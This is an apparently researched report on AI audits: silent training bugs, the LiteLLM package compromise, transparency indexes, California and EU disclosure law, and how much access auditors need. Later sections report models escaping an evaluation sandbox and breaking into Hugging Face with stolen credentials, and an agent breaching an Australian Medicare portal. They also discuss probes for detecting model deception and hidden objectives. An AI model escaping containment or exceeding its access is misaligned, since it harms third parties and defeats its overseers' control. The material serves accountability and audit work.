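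The error lasted so long partly because the loss still fell during training, as it does in a healthy run. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) add in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that the faulty averaging came from pretraining code. Pretraining usually packs text so that every batch has the same number of tokens, which makes this averaging correct, but answers in fine-tuning vary in length. Some people noticed that gradient accumulation gave a higher loss, but a popular explanation was rounding.

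Less is known about the effect on finished models. Unsloth trained the same small adapter with and without accumulation, and the distance between the resulting weights was 0.020 to 0.029, compared with 0.007 from rounding alone. This difference in weights does not show that the answers got worse. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on a family of open models, reports that its models performed worse than ones trained with other software, and attributes the gap largely to this error.

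Limozin and colleagues measured the effect in OpenRLHF, another toolkit with the same error. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight mathematics model three times in each configuration. Correcting the averaging raised the mean test score from 48.3 to 49.1, about as much as scores varied between identical runs. A separate fault in the DeepSpeed library had a much larger effect. Since September 2024, one of the library's memory-saving options had discarded the gradients from every small batch except the first. Correcting only that fault raised the score to 53.4, and correcting both raised it to 54.0. The averaging error may do more harm when answers vary more in length, but there is no good estimate of how many released models it damaged.

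A developer may also want to weight tokens unequally. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes averaging within each answer first, so that long answers count no more than short ones. If each small batch in the example held a single answer, 3.0 would be correct under that rule. An auditor therefore needs a record of the rule the developer intended. The report on *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil language model, includes such a record, stating how each fine-tuning run averaged its loss.

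### Research on silent training errors

Researchers call an error silent if training continues without a crash or warning. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers 88 silent errors with known causes. Users' code and training frameworks each caused 32% of them. Most of the rest came from mathematical operations, hardware and compilers. These shares may be different for errors that nobody has noticed.

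One of the 88 bugs affected BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that trained on 384 processors. Some of its layers had copies on several processors that should have stayed identical. The bug made DeepSpeed limit the size of the gradients on only one processor, so the copies drifted apart for ten days before anyone noticed.

Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that learns rules from well-written training programs and checks whether a new run follows them. A rule might require copies of a layer to match. They reproduced 20 real errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 within one training step. Existing methods detected two, according to the University of Michigan (2025), where the team works. TrainCheck also found six unknown bugs in popular libraries.

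Amazon's tool compares each part of a run with a trusted reference, such as the model's official code. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) reports that tests of 13 combinations of framework and newly released model found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. The comparisons were the first to reveal 29 of the silent problems. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that had passed the tool's tests for stable training. In one case, the software loaded parts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with rows and columns swapped. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, then fell, and the run still passed the stability tests. New models probably have more faults than older ones, so these figures are not a typical error rate, but they show that a smooth loss curve is poor evidence of correct training.

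Faulty processors can also corrupt training silently. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes how ByteDance dealt with 40 such incidents by replaying the exact workload and data that triggered each failure. To trace such a fault, a developer needs to know which individual processors ran each job, and a list of software versions does not include that.

### A compromised package

Attackers sometimes introduce a fault on purpose. LiteLLM, the project that Delve helped to certify, lets programs use many companies' models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two versions that stole passwords and access keys (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) to PyPI, the public site from which developers install Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of these versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before the site blocked them. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all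 LiteLLM installations were set to fetch the latest version automatically.

Developers had to find out whether they had installed LiteLLM during the attack, but the published times differ. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. The *Reminder* (2026) from CircleCI, a company that runs automated software builds, tells customers to check installations made between 10:39 and 16:00. A developer should use the longest window, because changing a password unnecessarily does much less harm than overlooking a stolen one.

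CircleCI also warns that some projects installed LiteLLM only because another package required it, so developers who checked only the packages they had chosen could miss the exposure. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the program and everything it needs, were safe because that image specified exact package versions. Five months later, Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, could still report only how many organisations the attack might have exposed.

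In October, attackers took over LiteLLM's release process and infected its Docker images as well as its PyPI package. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the official system built and signed the infected version, so a valid signature did not show that it was safe. Labels such as "latest" pointed to infected images for almost an hour after the infected version was removed from PyPI. A developer that had logged its image's hash could still tell which image it had run.

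This malware stole credentials and did not target training. But anyone with stolen keys might be able to replace a developer's data or weights, so an exposed developer should also check the hashes of its stored models.

### Tracing the affected models

The same procedure works for accidental and deliberate faults:

1. **Find the affected versions.** The developer needs the first and last faulty release, and the names of other toolkits with the same fault. The toolkit verl corrected its averaging in November 2025, but OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory still had the error in April 2026. The developer should also test the corrected version. In a forum thread, *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user of Transformers 4.46.1 still saw a much higher loss with accumulation.
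2. **Find the affected settings.** The averaging error needs batches with different numbers of tokens, and either accumulation or several processors that each average their own share. Updating does not always remove it. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a developer who writes a custom loss function must still use the token count that the library supplies. For a compromised package, the time of installation matters more than any setting.
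3. **Match the models.** The developer searches its records for runs with both an affected version and an affected setting, then adds every model that descends from one of those runs.
4. **Retest.** Ideally the developer repeats the affected stage with and without the fault, using several seeds, and compares the results on the tests that justified the release. If that costs too much, a short run can show whether the fault was active, though not how much it changed the finished model.
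5. **Notify users.** The notice should identify the exact models, describe the fault and its measured effect, and tell users what to do. A notice that a product is unaffected should include the reason. When attackers compromised Mistral's Python package in May 2026, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on that attack explained that its code never loads the package.

### An example with 200 models

Consider a company with 200 fine-tuned models, none of which was fine-tuned from another. It learns that some versions of its training library contain a fault that occurs only with a certain setting. It has records of the library version and settings for 150 of the models.

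| What the records show | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty version and affected setting | 20 | Affected |
| Faulty version, different setting | 40 | Not affected |
| Sound version | 90 | Not affected |
| No record | 50 | Unknown |

The fault affected between 20 and 70 of the 200 models. "We have identified 20 affected models" would be true but misleading, because many readers would assume that the other 180 were fine.

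The company might instead apply the rate among the documented models, 20 in 150, to the other 50. That adds about seven affected models, for a total of about 27. But the undocumented models may well be the oldest or the ones that teams built in a hurry, and if so their rate could be very different. The estimate might help the company plan its work, but a user can't learn from it whether a particular model is affected.

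Other evidence can narrow the range. If billing records show that 15 of the 50 models finished training before the first faulty version came out, the range becomes 20 to 55. Some faults also leave a symptom that anyone can test for. One problem that Wen and colleagues found was that the software did not train a model to end its replies, so a developer could look for models that fail to stop. The averaging error has no such obvious symptom, and Unsloth could measure its effect on the weights only by comparing them with those from a correct run.

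"Affected" here means that the faulty code ran. Retesting might show that only three of the 20 models behave noticeably differently, and the company should report that number separately. It should also tell users of the undocumented models that it doesn't know whether those models are affected. Researchers also face missing records. Limozin and colleagues showed that the two training faults had weakened the standard method that several papers used as a baseline for new methods. For two of those papers, they had to assume that the faults applied, because one team had not released its exact configuration and the other had not described its settings.

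### Who is responsible

Toolkit maintainers know which versions are faulty, but usually not who used them. Model builders know their own settings and customers, but few can check every line of the software they install. Maintainers should therefore publish the affected versions and settings, along with a small test that reveals the fault. Builders should search their records, retest their models and warn users. For models trained on a hosted fine-tuning service, the service's operator has to do the search.

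Hugging Face called the faulty averaging "mostly a default that should be updated by the end-user", but accepted that unintuitive defaults have to change. Users could have computed the loss themselves, but most had no reason to suspect the default function, and Hugging Face wrote that it had not meant that function to be customizable. A builder is still responsible for what it tells customers about its model, even when the fault began in the toolkit.

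Developers also have to decide when to update. Pinning dependencies to set versions protected developers from the malicious LiteLLM releases in March, but a developer who had pinned Transformers to a 2023 version would have kept the averaging error. PyPI suggests waiting a few days before installing new releases but allowing security updates immediately. A correction to a training calculation may not count as a security update, so someone has to read the release notes. Wen and colleagues traced 27 of the 61 problems they studied to software that the training frameworks depend on, and note that a framework can pin a version of that software that lacks an existing correction.

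### Whether one audit can serve many developers

Auditing each training library once looks far cheaper than having every developer's auditor examine it, and for some faults it would work. A single test, training on the same data with and without gradient accumulation, would have revealed the averaging error to everybody. But each developer benefits even if another pays for the audit, which may help explain why the error survived for three years after someone first found it.

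A component that passes its own tests can still fail in a particular run. Wen and colleagues found that some weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times the correct gradient when the software split the model's layers across eight processors. An audit on one processor would have missed this. They also cite a study of deep-learning software in which half of the bugs caused by dependencies appeared in a different component from the one that introduced them.

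A shared audit should therefore state the exact version, settings and models it covered. An auditor of a single developer could rely on it after confirming that the library's hash matches and that the developer's settings fall within those covered. The auditor should then run a brief check in the developer's configuration, such as comparing one training step with the same step in independently written software.

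Relying on one audit also means that a mistake by its auditor reaches every user of the library. Comparison with independent software gives some protection, but it would be impossible if everyone used the same audited toolkit. The Tulu team noticed its problem because models trained with other software did better. Limozin and colleagues confirmed their corrections by comparing the corrected OpenRLHF, which scored 54.0, with verl, which scored 53.8.

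## Publishing development information for outside checking

Outsiders could trace the averaging error in Transformers because anyone can read the library's code. Publication lets people check a developer's work without an invitation and choose their own questions. But developers decide most of what they publish, and readers cannot test much of it.

### What outsiders can test

To test a published statement, an outsider has to repeat the work or compare the statement with evidence the developer doesn't control. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports IBM's estimate that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Nobody outside IBM can check that estimate against the bills. But if a developer publishes a benchmark score along with the weights, test code and prompts, anyone with suitable hardware can run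 the test again.

| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can test | What an outsider has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Model card or system card | Scores on public tests, if the same version is available | Scores on private tests; that the tests used the released version |
| Training-data summary | Whether it names a given source; whether the named crawler visited one's own website | That the list is complete |
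| Safety framework | Whether promises changed between versions; whether promised reports appeared | That staff follow it |
| Incident report | Anything the victim also recorded | The cause; that nothing else happened |
| Open weights | The model's behaviour, and often its descent from another model | What data went in; who approved the release |
| Data, code, checkpoints and logs | The contents of the data; individual training steps | That the logs include every run; why staff made their choices |

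Safety frameworks are an example of both kinds. Readers can't watch a company apply its framework, but they can compare this year's text with last year's. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, concluded in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines.

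### System cards and the model that customers get

A system card usually covers the same topics as a model card, along with the filters and instructions around the model. Either card is useful only if readers know that it describes the model they are using.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one described in the safety report. One person did the scoring and a co-author audited the evidence, so small differences between companies mean little, but scoring error is less likely to explain a zero for all nine.

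OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers' programs request dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't list which dated versions those names correspond to. Anthropic came closest to linking its results to a released model, stating that it tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. However, some of its scores for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to report danger, but those scores may not describe the released model.

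A model can also change unnoticed when its name stays the same. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten successive releases over nineteen months. DeepSeek documented these releases, but other changes, such as a new filter or standing instruction, may go unannounced. Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies disclose every change to such components and repeat their safety tests when a model's abilities shift by more than a set amount.

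Outsiders might detect changes by testing a model regularly, but six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. Abraham and Bucknall therefore also want legal protection for good-faith testing.

Replicate, a company that runs other people's models, already identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. A tester can record the hash and request the same version a year later. The tester still has to trust Replicate to run that version, because outsiders can't hash the files on its servers. But to substitute a different version, Replicate would have to lie about which one it ran, and its own records could expose the lie.

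Different definitions make system cards hard to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish about whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. All three publish results, but Anthropic defines and measures some concepts differently. System cards do sometimes include unfavorable results, such as the notable decline disclosed for GPT-6 Astra.

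### Projects that publish nearly everything

Companies often call a model open when people can download its weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

A few projects publish much more. AI2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion weights, along with the data for each stage of training, the code and many intermediate checkpoints. Marin, a project that Stanford researchers started, also shares its work in progress. Its researchers describe experiments in a public forum before running them, and anyone can follow the training logs. A Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code of its Apertus models. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions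 about their documentation. Apertus 70B came first with 38 points out of 42, against an average of 26.9.

The KTH team's experiment with OLMo 2 1B and the discovery of ZebraLogic questions in Olmo 3's training data both depended on what AI2 had published. If Olmo 3 had been closed, Spiesberger and colleagues could at best have suspected the contamination from its scores.

Marin's researchers have published their mistakes too. The loss kept jumping while they were training a 32-billion-weight model, and they changed its architecture partway through. They later repeated the final stage of training because they found benchmark questions in the data and a flaw in how their software shuffled it. A company that released only the finished model could have left all of this out.

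Publication doesn't mean that anyone has looked, however. The ZebraLogic questions were in public data until somebody searched for them.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, an open training dataset of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers trained image generators such as Stable Diffusion on parts of it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material.

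Thiel could not download the images to inspect them, because possessing such material is a crime. LAION had published a score with each link that estimated how likely the image was to be unsafe, so he started with the highest scores. He submitted those links to PhotoDNA, a service that compares images with fingerprints of known abuse images. Unlike the hashes used to protect records, these fingerprints barely change when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. He then looked for other entries that resembled the matches, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the results.

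Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because PhotoDNA recognises only images already in its database and many of the links no longer worked. About one entry in 1.8 million was suspected, so a random sample of a million entries would probably have contained none. He needed the whole list and LAION's scores to know where to look.

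LAION withdrew the dataset at once. It removed 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Neither step affected existing copies of the original dataset or models already trained on it. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards.

A company's private image collection could have the same problem without any outsider finding out. But publication also made the links available to anyone, so developers should screen data for known abuse material before releasing it.

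### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies disclose. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The newest edition, from December 2025, has 100 indicators, each worth one point:

- 34 cover what goes into the model, such as data, labour and computing.
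- 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release.
- 36 cover its use, including the developer's policies and monitoring.

The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these submitted reports on their own practices, and the team compiled reports for the other six from public information, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then respond, which raised scores by an average of 9.7 points.

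The average final score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Scores varied widely among companies that release their models' weights. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

The gaps matter for audits. Companies disclosed little about their training data, and only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing the final training run used. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell how much this overlap raised the scores.

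The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41. Some of the fall comes from stricter scoring, since the team kept only nine of the earlier indicators unchanged and wrote 55 new ones. For example, a company used to get a point for any clear description of several abilities, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained for. Reduced disclosure also contributed. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped from 74% to 30%.

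EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, criticised the first edition in 2023 for factual errors and a bias against open models, and rescored one such model, BLOOM-Z, at 85%. It also objected that the index gave too much weight to things a company can easily fix by changing its documentation. The newer indicators partly address this objection, because a developer now has to release code and prompts before the team counts a test as reproducible. But the index covers only companies, so AI2 and the Swiss consortium don't appear in it. A company can also earn some points by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

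A high score therefore means a company has answered many questions, but the answers may be wrong. The index is most useful to an auditor as a list of things to ask for.

### NIST's draft on public documentation

Companies would be easier to compare if they used the same template. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which contains one template for datasets and one for models. NIST accepted comments until 16 September. It plans to revise the draft, and the revision may be final. NIST will then submit the revised version as a proposal for an international standard.

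Use of the draft, AI 300-1, is voluntary. Its requirements apply only to developers who say their documents conform to it, but outsiders can at least test that claim. Amironesei and Dunietz want documents to be correct, up to date, easy to find, and written during the work instead of at the end, with versions for both people and software. They recommend leaving out private and proprietary information, and accept that internal records will often be more thorough. They add that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions, which is an optimistic version of Power's argument about auditing.

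The draft covers datasets and models but not whole systems. It defines a model as the architecture and weights, so filters, standing instructions and search tools are outside its scope. NIST explains that methods for documenting systems are less mature. The Center for Democracy and Technology had already asked for clearer guidance on systems when NIST circulated an outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The gap is serious because a developer could fill in the model template perfectly for the bank's mortgage assistant, and readers would still know nothing about prompt 13. Similarly, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* concludes that to establish whether a deployed agent is the one its operator documented, an auditor needs records of the tools and controls in force as well as the model's identity.

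### What California and the EU require developers to publish

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to publish a report when they release a new model, covering its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. These larger developers must also publish a safety framework and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

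Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years so a later investigator could compare it with the published one. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* explains that under this design, companies disclose their practices and the government verifies what they say.

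The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. In the European Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets, the names of their web crawlers, and the web domains that supplied the most text or images. Large companies must list the top 10% of domains by volume. They must also state whether they used customers' data or text generated by other models.

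A newspaper could look for its domain in the list and compare the crawler's name with the visits in its own server logs. If its domain is missing, it may still be among the 90% of domains left off the list. The summary doesn't list individual articles or books, and a company that licensed private data doesn't have to name the publisher. The summary would not have settled the claim about model M and benchmark B, because the auditor had to search the actual data files.

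### Why the Hugging Face breach may have escaped SB 53

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and a breach in July 2026 showed how narrow that term is. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off and the models confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. The models escaped through an unknown flaw, reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), OpenAI had learned of the problem only from Hugging Face's disclosure.

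*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the breach with the law's four categories of incident. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

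Each part of the fourth category is open to argument. The models got past OpenAI's restrictions, but the public doesn't know whether they tried to hide it. The test was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment, so Arnold and Llerena think an attack on a real company arguably falls outside what it was designed to elicit. KQED, however, reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet, because a breach with little damage is far less serious than mass injury. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

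IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* likewise finds that the breach probably fell below the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) state more firmly in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* that it did not trigger mandatory reporting. These are commentators' readings, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

The public would not have learned much even from a reportable incident. The developer has 15 days to notify the state's emergency office, and the notice must include little more than a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena also point out that officials often need an incident report to find out whether a model deceived anyone or has become more dangerous, but the law makes those findings a condition of reporting. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards,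 whether or not anyone was harmed.

### Public disclosure and timely notice

OpenAI has since disclosed much more than these laws seem to require. Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June. Other developers can look for the same faults in their own agents, and researchers can see which failures recur.

The list doesn't show how common such failures are. To judge that, readers would need to know how many tasks the agents carried out, how OpenAI searched for misconduct and which cases it left out. A company that searches harder will find more cases, so counting published cases could make the most candid developer look the most dangerous. According to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers as of July to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment. The lack of disclosures from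 other developers is weak evidence that their models haven't escaped.

Publication months later is also of little use to a victim. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable". With prompt notice, officials could have fixed the weakness, changed passwords and saved their server logs before routine deletion. They needed to know when the breach happened and which accounts were involved. A developer should often keep those details out of a public report until the victim has fixed the weakness.

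The three-month gap could mean that OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect the breach until September, or that OpenAI knew in June and failed to warn the victim. An incident report should give separate times for the event, its discovery, the notice to the victim and the publication. The victim can check the times of the event and the notice against its own records.

Data protection law covers part of this problem. HSF Kramer explains that in the UK and EU, an incident can be a personal data breach even if no human attacker was involved. The organisation responsible for the data generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell the regulator. But that organisation is usually the victim, so the rule does little to make an agent's developer warn the organisation.

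### What publishing costs, and some partial remedies

Companies usually withhold information to protect trade secrets. Wan and colleagues also suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, since a list of sources could become evidence against them. But IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the inputs to its model, so a company can disclose them and stay in business. A developer whose main advantage is its data may lose more than IBM by doing so.

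Privacy limits what even a willing developer can release. The bank could not publish the transcripts used to train its mortgage assistant, and removing customers' names might not conceal their identities. It could publish the number of transcripts, the filtering code and a hash of the transcript file, and give an auditor confidential access to check the contents.

Publishing some development information could help people do harm. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) warns that details of a model's training methods can help malicious actors build a similar one. Publishing a detailed report of how a model helped with a biological weapon during a test would be more dangerous. A developer can instead publish only the test's name, the pass mark and the verdict, but outsiders then have to take the verdict on trust.

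Selective reporting is harder to deal with because every published statement may be true. Anderljung and colleagues note that tobacco companies concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years. Wan and colleagues found that only four of the 13 AI companies had evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results at the time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that developers of leading models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI.

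A developer can make selective reporting easier to detect by publishing a hash of its test plan before testing and the plan itself later. Suppose it plans 40 safety tests. Before running them, it writes the tests and pass marks in a file, adds a long random number and publishes the file's hash. The random number prevents outsiders from using the hash to confirm a guess at the contents. A year later, when the plan is no longer sensitive, the developer publishes the file. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the file hasn't changed. If the system card reported only 34 tests, readers can ask what happened to the other six.

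The hash doesn't show that the 34 reported results are true. The developer might have run the tests secretly before it published the plan, or might refuse to open the file if the results are bad. It could reduce the risk of refusal by announcing the opening date in advance and leaving a copy with someone independent.

Developers who cannot release their training data could still let people search it. AI2 offers a tool that finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer. A company with confidential data could offer a narrower service, in which an author submits a paragraph and learns whether the data contains it. The company would have to limit searches to stop people from reconstructing the data. The author would also need some assurance that the index covers all the training data, which only someone with access to the training records could give.

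## Choosing what access to give an auditor

An auditor needs confidential access to check many claims, so developers have to decide what to show. It makes sense to start from the claim and work out what evidence would settle it, so that the auditor sees enough to check the claim without being shown secrets unnecessarily.

### What each kind of access can answer

| Access | What the auditor can do | A question it can answer | What it leaves open |
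|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send inputs and read the answers | Does the mortgage assistant ask about income? | How it behaves on inputs nobody tried |
| Output probabilities | See how likely the model considered each possible token | Is a benchmark question unusually easy for it to predict? | Whether the question was in its training data |
| Internal activations | See the numbers each layer computes for an input | Does the model register a user's politics? | How it acquired the habit |
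| Weights | Rerun any answer, search for failures, retrain the model | Can brief retraining restore an ability the developer tried to remove? | Who approved the release |
| Training data | Search the files | Do they contain a given question? | Whether the training run read them |
| Logs | Trace runs, changes and approvals | Which run produced the released weights? | Why someone made a change |
| Documents | Read policies, test reports and minutes | When did the developer set its pass mark? | Whether staff follow the policy |
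| Staff | Ask questions and follow up | Why did engineer 31 change the prompt? | Whether people remember correctly |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines "black-box" access as the ability only to query a model, "white-box" access as full access to its weights and activations, and "grey-box" access as anything in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer made the model, such as code, data and documents. An auditor may need this information even with full access to the model.

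### Whether queries are enough

Queries can reveal a model's failures, but no finite number of them can show that it has none. If a model fails on one random input in a million, 10,000 random queries have only about a 1% chance of finding a failure. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Queries also show only the combined behaviour of a model and its filters, so a refusal may come from a filter even if the model itself would have answered.

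An auditor who has the weights can search for failures more systematically, using software that repeatedly computes how to change an input to make a forbidden answer more likely. This is harder with text than with images, because words can't change gradually, but approximate methods exist. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples, which has almost entirely undone the safety training of some language models. Activations can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, if a classifier can't predict from a chatbot's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot probably isn't tailoring its answers to the user's politics.

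In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that query access is the minimum an informative audit needs. Queries work on any kind of model, show how it actually behaves and carry less risk than deeper access. Cen and Alur don't rule out deeper access, but they leave open when an auditor needs it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were designed on open models, so an auditor limited to queries can still gain some of the benefits of white-box methods.

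### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal and colleagues tested how much access helps and whether other resources can replace it. They trained "probes", small neural networks that carry out an audit, and varied three things:

- **Access.** The probe saw the model's answer alone, then its output probabilities or raw score, then more and more of its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.
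- **Data.** The auditor could make more or fewer queries.
- **Compute.** The probe had more or fewer parameters.

They ran each combination 64 times with different random seeds.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, across 1,650 small classifiers. The gap can range from 0 to 1. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see the outputs mainly needs more of them.

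For the manipulation task, Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers and a developer who sometimes reported the model's response to a different input. They scored the probe by the chance that it ranked a random manipulated response above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's prediction, the probe scored about 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had. Adding the raw score raised the average by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added another 0.05, bringing the average to only about 0.69. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

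In the lie-detection task, the probe judged replies from four language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion weights. In the training examples, the model had been instructed to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. On the same scoring scale, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

| Task | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
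|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (error) | Falls by 0.01–0.03 | Falls by 0.04–0.10, with larger probes | Falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Manipulated responses (score) | Rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 per model, but not with predictions alone | Little effect beyond the smallest probes |
| Lies (score) | Rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer | Rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Rises by at most 0.035, with 3,000 transcripts |

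Queries can therefore largely replace access in a fairness audit. They came close to doing so in lie detection, where the average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Combining the larger set of transcripts with the hidden layer gave 0.98. The trade-off varied by model, and for Mistral more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. In the manipulation task, nothing could replace access because the prediction alone contained no useful signal. An auditor who had the weights would not need a probe for that task, since they could run the query and compare the answers.

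These results support Casper and colleagues on deception but not on fairness. They also suggest that a developer could sometimes offer one layer's activations instead of full access. But access helped much less in detecting kinds of lies the probe had not seen in training, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful aim. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More data often made this worse, probably because the probes learned details of the training examples instead of general signs of lying.

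These figures are a weak basis for audit rules. The small classifiers took five numbers as input and had fewer than 900 weights each. Goyal and colleagues trained the fairness probes on 1,155 classifiers whose true gaps they knew, whereas an auditor of a leading model has one model and doesn't know its true gap. Their charts also show whichever of the 64 runs did best on the test data, a choice a real auditor could not make. On the other hand, a better method might achieve more with the same access. The language models were of realistic size, but the test covered only one task, built from a benchmark.

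The experiments also left out weights, training data, logs and documents. The best evidence on those is a contest that Goyal and colleagues cite. A team with a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. The contest doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and methods into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

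| Level | Time | Main access | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Practice that differs from the documents; any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
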